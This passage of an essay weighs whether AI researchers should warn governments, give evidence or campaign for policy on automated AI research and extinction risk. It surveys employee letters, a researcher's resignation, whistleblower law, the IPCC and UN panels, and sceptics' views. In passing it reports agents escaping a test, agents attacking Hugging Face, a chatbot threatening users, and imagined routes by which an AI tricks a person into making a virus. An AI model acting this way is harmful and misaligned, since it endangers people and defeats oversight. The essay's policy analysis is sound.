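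- **Prepare for the effects.** Governments would draw up emergency plans, for example, and help citizens to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

The wording is cautious, and most of the specific measures are things policymakers "should consider". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research organisation where Chan works, is much less cautious and refers plainly to a "speed limit on capabilities growth". Either way, this is issue advocacy, although the technical part would be useful even to a reader who rejected every proposal.

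The information argument is weakest when it moves from what companies should disclose to what individual researchers should do. The company owns the records, and the proposed mandatory reports and auditors would reveal the information without any researcher taking a public position. If governments adopted those measures, the argument would be a much weaker case for individual advocacy, but so far they mostly haven't. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws, including California's, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

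### Timing

Legislatures often take years to pass a law and put it into effect, while the Anthropic figure rose 25 percentage points in five months. If automated research sharply accelerated progress, a government that waited for proof might have no time left to act. Supporters of early advocacy conclude that researchers should press for preparations now, while the evidence is incomplete.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a three-paragraph employee letter from July 2026, relies heavily on this reasoning. Its signatories warn that automating AI research could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control them. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow everyone down together don't exist. Their one request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

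An early version of the letter had 1,171 signatories. By August 2, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded his own company. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

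All of the signatories worked for frontier AI companies, but they weren't all researchers in the ordinary sense. Pachocki signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, and many technical staff. So did Dario Amodei, listed as Anthropic's chief executive, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. According to the website, the signatories' personal comments don't necessarily represent any company's views. But Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

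That headline goes further than the letter, whose signatories asked for the ability to slow development, not for a slowdown. The blogger thezvi stresses this difference in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He thinks the narrow wording allowed people to sign despite disagreeing about how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to act. Danny Sawyer of Google, for instance, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

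Sawyer's reason for acting early is probably the best one, since it doesn't depend on any particular forecast. Most versions of the timing argument do, and the forecasts come largely from developers and people close to them. Chan and colleagues cite extrapolations suggesting that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they call these tentative. The extrapolations are based on the assumption that the length of task AI can complete will keep doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024.

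Urgency also doesn't show which measure to choose. If a government created a power to halt research in data centres for an emergency that never came, it would still have that power afterwards. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government could misuse badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

### Responsibility

Someone who helps to create a danger has a stronger duty to reduce it than a bystander. Keeping quiet breaks that duty if other people bear the risk without having agreed to it. The physicist Leo Szilard acted on a similar view in 1945, when he organised the atomic bomb petition that Teller declined to sign. In 2026 the best-known person to act on such a view was Jacob Coxon.

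Coxon, a researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. This work helped make the models more capable, so the argument from responsibility applies more strongly to him than to an outside evaluator. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, the post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune.

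Coxon spoke for himself, as a former employee. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that many people called him a whistleblower, but he rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. His critics see his resignation as part of a coordinated plan to bring in regulation that suits the largest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, some of whom quickly spread his statements.

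His colleagues could confirm or deny his claim about what they believe, and some confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), was among those who backed him publicly in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, though he considered the risk from current models relatively low. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking in a personal capacity, said that concern tends to increase with seniority, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. These statements are decent evidence that some senior staff really do have this fear, but they don't show how many others share it or whether it is justified.

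Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly is harder to assess. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead companies to do so later. His charge is consistent with this if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, but then it is a judgement about the industry rather than an account of something he saw.

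Forlini's main complaint was that Coxon didn't explain what anyone should do. That seems a little harsh, since a person can have a duty to warn without knowing the remedy, and a pretraining researcher has no particular training in regulation. Coxon went slightly further at a New York City Council hearing in October. *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (news.at, 2026) quotes him as saying that some kind of slowdown at the frontier may be necessary.

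The argument from responsibility is weakest when people use it to infer a right to prescribe policy from a duty to warn. A company whose factory has poisoned a river owes its neighbours the truth and a clean-up, but it does not follow that its managers should write the water law. Having caused the harm may even count against them, since people usually want someone else to decide what happens next. The argument also doesn't settle how a researcher should meet her responsibility. She could make the models safer from inside the company, refuse to work on the most dangerous ones, or leave.

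### What protects or deters employees who speak

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares in the company would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating Anthropic's value. He still had a financial interest through his equity in OpenAI, but giving up the Anthropic shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. His departure also shows that researchers can lose money by speaking out. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

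Contracts can be a stronger deterrent. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

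A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, relays a similar accusation against Anthropic. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, the company put hidden non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. The accusation comes from a hostile critic who relies partly on former employees. Both this accusation and the one against OpenAI concern past agreements, not current ones.

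Whistleblower law helps some of these people, but less than the name suggests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the most directly relevant American law. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. There are two important limits:

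- The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might well fall outside it.
- It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A post on X isn't one of these.

The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. These protections do not help someone who thinks the rules allow too much, which was closer to Coxon's position.

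A New York City bill sponsored by the council's speaker, Julie Menin, would give whistleblowers part of any fines or penalties recovered after they report violations by AI companies (Cattan and Nahmias, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI*). It was still a proposal in October. The payment might make up for lost equity, but again only where there is a violation to report.

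The July letter is weak evidence of how safe it is to dissent, because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with it. Hubinger and Marks provide better evidence, since they supported Coxon, a departing colleague who had just accused their employer of irresponsibility. But that evidence is also limited, because Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. A better test would be how a company treats an employee who publicly opposes a law it wants, or supports one it is trying to stop.

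### Capacity

A survey that Mittelsteadt cites suggests that many governments lack the staff to assess frontier models themselves. Officials therefore depend on outside advice, which will come mainly from lobbyists if researchers stay silent.

New York's city council can't test a frontier model, and it had trouble even getting the companies to attend its hearing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them, and the council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which hadn't responded. Cattan and Nahmias reported before the hearing that the four largest companies planned to send policy and safety officials. Besides Coxon, the council also expected Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Without these former researchers, council members would have had far less help judging what the companies told them.

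This is an argument for independent expertise, which not every researcher can provide. A researcher who still works for a developer may know more than Turner or Kokotajlo about the company's latest models, but she also has more to lose by contradicting her employer. If she repeats the company's position, the council gets no independent view beyond what the company has already told it.

Governments can also hire researchers, as Britain has done for its AI Security Institute, whose researchers reported one of the 2026 incidents. A government with enough such researchers would need volunteers much less. Free advice might even delay hiring if officials come to rely on it. Chan and colleagues suggest publicly funding outside bodies that can measure what AI systems do. That seems a sounder long-term answer than hoping that well-informed people will resign.

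### From knowing more to recommending

If researchers know more than officials about what AI systems can do, it follows fairly directly that they should disclose what they know when they lawfully can, and testify when a legislature asks. The argument that they should also recommend policies needs a further premise about why their knowledge makes their recommendations worth having.

Some policy questions fall mostly within researchers' expertise. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might have to test some automated research systems on networks with no outside connection. Whether that would contain an AI system is largely a technical question, and someone who has watched agents escape from a test is well placed to answer it. But a limit on how fast capabilities may grow raises what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that requires expertise from more than one field, so knowing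 how a model works answers only part of it.

The signatories of the July letter show that people can understand AI research without knowing how to design policy for it. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam supported the request for pacing tools but wrote that he didn't know what form they should take. About a week later, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offered 23 recommendations. Fist, Khan and colleagues work at the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, where turning concerns into specific proposals is more a part of the job. But they read the letter as a claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, when the signatories had written only that leading companies believe they *could* be close. Researchers who stay in the discussion can correct such mistakes.

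Researchers can also supply the premise by working with experts from other fields. The legal scholar Christoph Winter, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek co-wrote the September paper with computer scientists. Their recommendations therefore deserve more weight than the same list would from Pachocki alone, though Korinek also lists Anthropic as an affiliation.

A researcher who takes part in policy as a citizen needs no special knowledge, but her job title then shouldn't give her extra influence. In practice it will, which is why so many researchers add that they are speaking in a personal capacity. This makes clear that they aren't speaking for their employer, but the audience still knows who the employer is.

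Some people in the AI safety community want more researchers to leave technical work and campaign for particular laws. They argue that a safety technique is of little use if companies skip it to keep up with rivals, and that only governments can bind every company at once. On this view, a researcher may do more good by explaining to a senator why alignment remains unsolved than by writing another good paper on it. Kokotajlo made this kind of move when he left OpenAI for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that he runs.

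The argument for leaving a company to do policy advocacy is plausible while technically skilled advocates are scarce, but scarcity alone is not enough. Researchers who leave lose access to current information, and their knowledge soon goes out of date when AI's share of a company's research can grow as fast as it did at Anthropic. They also lose influence inside the company, such as OpenAI's researchers had over the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. And researchers who are good at experiments are not necessarily good at persuading legislators. The case for leaving is strongest for researchers who can persuade legislators, whose technical work others could take over, and whose warnings the company has already ignored.

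## The case for giving evidence without recommending policy

Researchers could take a middle course between keeping quiet and campaigning for a law by collectively establishing what the evidence shows and stopping there. In Pielke's terms, this would make them arbiters or brokers instead of advocates. The hard part is deciding what counts as established when experts disagree. Climate science has had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for this since 1988, and proposals for AI often borrow from it.

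### How the IPCC works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews what scientists know about the climate and does no research of its own. It has published six full assessments, which it describes as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) explains how the panel produces an assessment.

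Governments and organisations nominate experts and send in their CVs and publications. A bureau of experts then chooses the authors from these nominees, looking for expertise on the topic and a balance of regions, disciplines, institutions, and men and women. The authors divide into three working groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, so that people vouch only for findings near their own field.

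The groups meet repeatedly and argue, without voting, until they agree on a statement or find that they can't. Outside reviewers comment on several drafts. The authors express any remaining uncertainty in standard terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. Readers can then see how sure the authors are, and authors who disagree can set out rival interpretations instead of pretending to agree.

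Governments rejoin the process at the end, when their delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers, the most prominent part of the report, line by line. The delegates can change the wording, but the scientists can veto any change that departs from the evidence. Once governments have approved the summary, they aren't supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations. Much of the summary's value comes from this approval, since a minister can't easily dismiss findings that her own delegation accepted.

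The veto works better against false statements than against omissions. In 2014 governments removed from one summary charts that sorted countries' emissions by income, although the charts remained in the longer report. Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

A more serious problem for AI is that consensus favours moderate findings. Scientists agree most easily on expected outcomes they can quantify, so an unlikely disaster may get less space than it deserves. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but that range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists didn't yet understand well enough to model. Bommasani accepts the criticism and notes that AI experts disagree most about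 extreme risks. A panel that published only what its members agreed on might therefore say least about loss of control, where people like Coxon most want governments to act.

### A proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks AI policy lacks a process of this kind. Universities, companies and journalists produce evidence, and a few bodies summarise it, but he knew of none that helped researchers reach agreement where they didn't already have it. He wants NeurIPS, the leading academic conference on AI, to do this. More than 16,000 people attended it in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers for 2025.

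He suggests starting with cheap trials. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, or invite papers that survey expert opinion and reconcile conflicting results. It could also hold debates at the conference, with surveys before and after to find out how far researchers agree.

One question he would give them is which tests of AI models to trust. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which tests meet that standard. Another question is what threshold should trigger safety rules. An order by President Joe Biden required developers to report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but experts still disagree about whether computing power is a good guide to risk.

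Researchers could settle part of each question. They can judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure and what it costs to run, though Bommasani leaves policymakers to decide how much cost to impose. They can also compare how well different measures predict danger. But this work can't determine the threshold at which a rule should start to apply, because someone has to decide whether it is worse to burden harmless models with a low threshold or to miss dangerous ones with a high one.

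Bommasani expects many people at NeurIPS to object that the conference is for science, not policy. He replies that it already shapes scientific consensus, because peer review marks some findings as credible. It also already invites papers on policy topics such as copyright and model licensing. Its scope has also kept changing. A paper on gathering feedback about AI from people of many cultures won an award in 2024, but nobody would have thought it belonged there in 1987. He would keep to questions that depend heavily on technical expertise and avoid ideological ones, such as whether regulating AI is a good idea.

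These are good reasons to think the conference could take up policy, but not that outsiders would trust its conclusions. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, and he thinks it can manage conflicts of interest much as it does in peer review. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference. But peer review deals with a conflict by sending the paper to another reviewer, and there may be too few experts without a conflict if a finding about thresholds affects the employers of a large share of them.

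Others will object that AI researchers disagree too deeply. When Bommasani wrote, some experts expected AI to take over all human work by 2027, while others regarded it as an ordinary technology. He answers that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty before they agree on the answer. For example, experts broadly agree that openly released models should be judged by how much danger they add to what already exists, although they disagree about how much that is. This consensus is modest, but a legislature can at least use it to decide what to measure.

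### The two international bodies

Two international bodies now do part of this work, and Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and the British government then commissioned Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The first full edition had 96 expert authors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD.

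The authors summarise evidence and record existing agreement. They include work that hasn't been peer reviewed and judge each source by its originality, its impact and its openness about methods and limitations. Using such work is probably unavoidable when companies publish much of the evidence, though it makes the result depend more on the authors' judgement.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Their annual report is supposed to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The mandate excludes military uses, so the panel can't assess Anthropic's claim that Claude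 isn't reliable enough to operate autonomous weapons.

The resolution doesn't require governments to approve the panel's text. The panel can therefore report every year, whereas the IPCC takes six or seven years, but no government has committed itself to the findings. The resolution also left the panel without rules of procedure. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in guiding the panel and nominating its members. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

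The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on July 1, 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. It warns chiefly that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI systems can do. The panel also found that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The next annual report is due before a May 2027 meeting in New York.

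Maria Ressa, a journalist and the panel's other co-chair, said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. But The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) describes the panel as urging governments to cooperate more and invest in technical expertise. Ressa went further when she called the risks of the current path "too high", in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That judgment depends on a view about how much risk is acceptable, which she can't get from the evidence.

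António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He isn't a member of the panel, so this is closer to the intended division of labour, in which scientists report and a political official draws the conclusion.

Critics also question the panel's independence. Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Disclosure helps readers judge a member's ties to a company but does not remove those ties.

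A panel that reviews existing research also depends on the quality of that research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI researchers publish quickly and check each other's results too little. They cite an influential 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. Politicians used it to justify spending cuts before other researchers found errors in its calculations. Even if the paper had only reported its findings, it could still have misled governments. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI researchers to register their experiments in advance and publish negative results, which would give a panel better evidence to review.

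### Whether researchers can keep values out

The middle position depends on researchers being able to report facts without making value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied that they can in a 1953 paper called *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner observed that we would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

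Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and whoever makes the decision can supply the values. He added that one finding may bear on many decisions, and an error may do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. The IPCC's vocabulary comes close to putting this advice into practice.

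The release of an AI model makes a useful test. Suppose that releasing a safe model gains *B*, releasing an unsafe one loses *L*, and holding it back gains and loses nothing. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected value of release is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

and this is positive only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). Someone who thinks the loss would be nine times the gain (*L* = 9*B*) should release the model if the probability of harm is below 10 per cent. Someone who puts the loss at 99 times the gain should insist on less than 1 per cent.

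Suppose the testers estimate the probability at 3 per cent. With *L* at 9*B*, release has an expected gain of 0.7*B*. With *L* at 99*B*, it has an expected loss of 2*B*. Two legislators who assign these different values to *L* could therefore accept everything the testers found and still reach opposite decisions.

If the testers had simply announced that the model was "safe", they would have made the decision for both legislators. A model with a 3 per cent chance of harm is safe enough to release only if *L* is less than about 32 times *B*, and no test of the model can show that. The testers would have assumed this without saying so, and perhaps without noticing.

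So the testers should report the 3 per cent, as Jeffrey advised. Rudner had anticipated this answer. He would say that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent is accepting the claim that 3 per cent is the right figure, and she still has to decide when she has checked it enough. This is true, but the remaining difficulty is often small. If the testers give a range of 2 to 5 per cent, both legislators can still decide, because the whole range is below one legislator's limit of 10 per cent and above the other's limit of 1 per cent. More precision would help only someone whose limit falls inside the range, which means someone who puts *L* between 19 and 49 times *B*.

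Values also enter earlier, while researchers are producing the numbers. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed experiments on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists classified the same slides of liver tissue differently, and they had to decide how to treat borderline cases. People who test AI models make similar choices, such as how long to spend trying to provoke dangerous behaviour and whether an ambiguous run counts as a failure. They can publish these choices and recalculate the result under different ones, which doesn't remove the values but lets readers see how much the result depends on them.

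Testers can count failures over a thousand trial runs, but nobody has a comparable record for human extinction, and people dispute whether probabilities mean much there. Where the probabilities do have a basis, the example suggests that researchers should estimate *p* and someone else should set *L*. It also suggests that a company shouldn't set *L* alone. The company gets much of *B* while other people may bear much of *L*, so it will accept too much risk if it counts only its own losses.

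### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

Legislators also have to decide how much evidence to demand when they pass a law. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Newsom vetoed the bill five days later and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The newsletter Transformer noted that many of those who wanted evidence-based policy opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

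Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get, since companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. Legislators who wait for proof before requiring disclosure may therefore wait a long time.

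Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a similar danger with AI. The comparison is imperfect, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* concedes, because some AI company leaders themselves draw attention to the risks. But demanding more evidence can delay a law, whatever the motive.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules can require a developer to register a model, report serious incidents or obtain an outside risk assessment. Limited evidence may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on some use, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 such measures and found in February 2025 that the United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one, a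 government institute to study AI risks. California has since added protection for some whistleblowers.

Reversing the release example shows why this distinction makes sense. If a needless rule causes a loss of *C* and a needed one prevents a loss of *D*, the rule is worth adopting when the probability that it is needed exceeds *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *C* is some paperwork and *D* is a serious accident, a small probability is enough. If the rule would keep a valuable model off the market, *C* is much larger and so is the required probability. A call for a high standard of evidence is therefore partly a judgement about the size of these losses, as Rudner would have expected.

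The 17 academics can fairly reply that they asked for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy. Their 2024 statement also supported more transparency, suggested a registry of capable models and called for a system to give early warning of dangerous ones. In it they proposed a blueprint that sets out policy responses to possible developments, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about what AI will do could still agree in advance on how to respond if it happens.

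Casper and colleagues find this too vague because the statement gave regulators no specific role in the registry or in incident reporting. They also complain that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks. In October 2024 the group added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't say which.

The two sides have since moved closer. Five of the 17 contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), written by an expert group that advised Newsom. In July 2025 all 17, with three others, urged policymakers to act even while the evidence was thin. They wanted governments to protect outsiders who test models in good faith and to make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, including to the public. They acknowledged that the tobacco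 industry had exploited scientific uncertainty. This time they also listed several commercial ties.

The two groups still disagree, mostly about how much evidence should come before restrictions on what companies may build or sell. But both now recommend laws, which goes beyond the middle position of giving evidence without recommending policy. A panel that wanted to give only evidence could report what each disclosure rule would probably reveal and cost, and leave the choice to legislators.

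## The view that extinction risk is overstated, and what follows from it

Two legislators who accept the same probability of harm can still disagree about whether to release a model, and for human extinction there is no agreed probability. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10 per cent within a decade. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all". LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so experts themselves disagree about the risk.

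People who think extinction risk is overstated have different reasons. LeCun doubts that the present kind of AI can become intelligent enough to pose that risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform society and think nobody can produce a usable estimate of the probability of extinction. Others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing.

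### LeCun's doubts about current AI

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded and now chairs AMI Labs. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports the argument he made in Seoul on October 12, 2026. Outside mathematics and software, he said, current systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated. They don't understand the physical world well enough, so he thinks AI needs a new kind of system that can predict what will happen next, as people do. He also expects progress to come gradually in many fields, which would rule out the sudden arrival of a machine able to dominate humanity.

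*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that LeCun also argues that the urge to dominate is a biological trait, which a machine wouldn't have merely because it was intelligent.

LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is large, because much AI research is software work. If current systems can do a good part of that work, they might help build the new kind of AI he thinks is missing. He may be right that language models aren't enough, but that doesn't show that their successors are far away, and his own company is trying to build one. His argument about motive is also less reassuring than it sounds, because most people who fear a loss of control worry about a system that causes damage while pursuing a goal someone gave it, which requires no urge to dominate.

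LeCun said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. That's an odd comparison for someone who opposes slowing AI development, since aviation became safe through decades of compulsory certification and public investigation of crashes.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will change a great deal. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. But they expect the change to be slow, because before a new capability affects the economy, someone has to turn it into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. In a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said this would take decades. He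 also called threats to humanity's existence "valid things to worry about", which is much milder than LeCun's dismissal.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the economy but not of the dangers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, is their reply to his essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). It concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before doing damage. On misuse, it argues separately that restricting the best private models gains little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind them.

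They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own software, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They cite automated bug-finding software as a precedent, which has outperformed people for years. This software is freely available to attackers, but defenders have better access to the systems they want to test, and it became one of the defenders' main tools.

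Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The responsibility criterion makes sense for misuse, where limiting a model's release burdens the toolmaker because of what a criminal might do. It is much less helpful for loss of control. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and Forlini notes that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. A law on how OpenAI tests its agents would burden the party that caused the harm, after the harm had happened.

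The argument from slow adoption also assumes that AI's abilities won't suddenly jump. Narayanan (2026) acknowledges this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that such a process will begin within 2 to 10 years and will overturn earlier estimates of what AI can't do. The two sides therefore agree on what would refute the thesis but disagree about whether it will happen. Chan and colleagues don't settle the question, because their range for the speed of automated research includes both acceleration and slowdown.

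Some of the original essay's predictions are easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that both predictions have failed or soon will. But the persuasion prediction covers only getting people to act against their own interests, so an AI that wins debates wouldn't refute it.

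### Present harms and missing details

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that AI is already causing harm and that constant attention to extinction has made matters worse, partly by enriching the companies he most wants to restrain. He accepts Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but sees less reason to believe that these people have broad expertise in how the world works outside their technical field, which is the competence argument again. He adds that even if a superintelligent machine wanted power, someone would still have to explain how it could kill every human, and he has never seen anyone do so convincingly.

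Scripps News put that question to both sides in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared designing a lethal virus to building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a smarter AI might trick a person into making the virus and releasing it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book predicting extinction, suggested that an AI might use an automated laboratory.

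If Xing is right, this route is less likely. Soares could reply that a superior intelligence would find another, but that reply is hard to test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Those who warn of extinction could partly answer her by predicting earlier events, such as an AI system making a known virus without human help.

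Alarm about extinction could draw attention and money away from present harms even if extinction were likely. Whether it does probably depends partly on the policy. A law that makes companies report serious incidents would help with ordinary harms as well as extreme ones, while research on controlling a future superintelligence does little for someone whose loan application a faulty system wrongly rejected.

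### Why extinction probabilities may be too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor make their argument about numbers in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they still list as foundational in *At a glance*, a guide to their own work. They start from legitimacy, arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability should be able to explain where that probability came from. They consider the ways a forecaster might justify a probability of extinction and conclude that none works.

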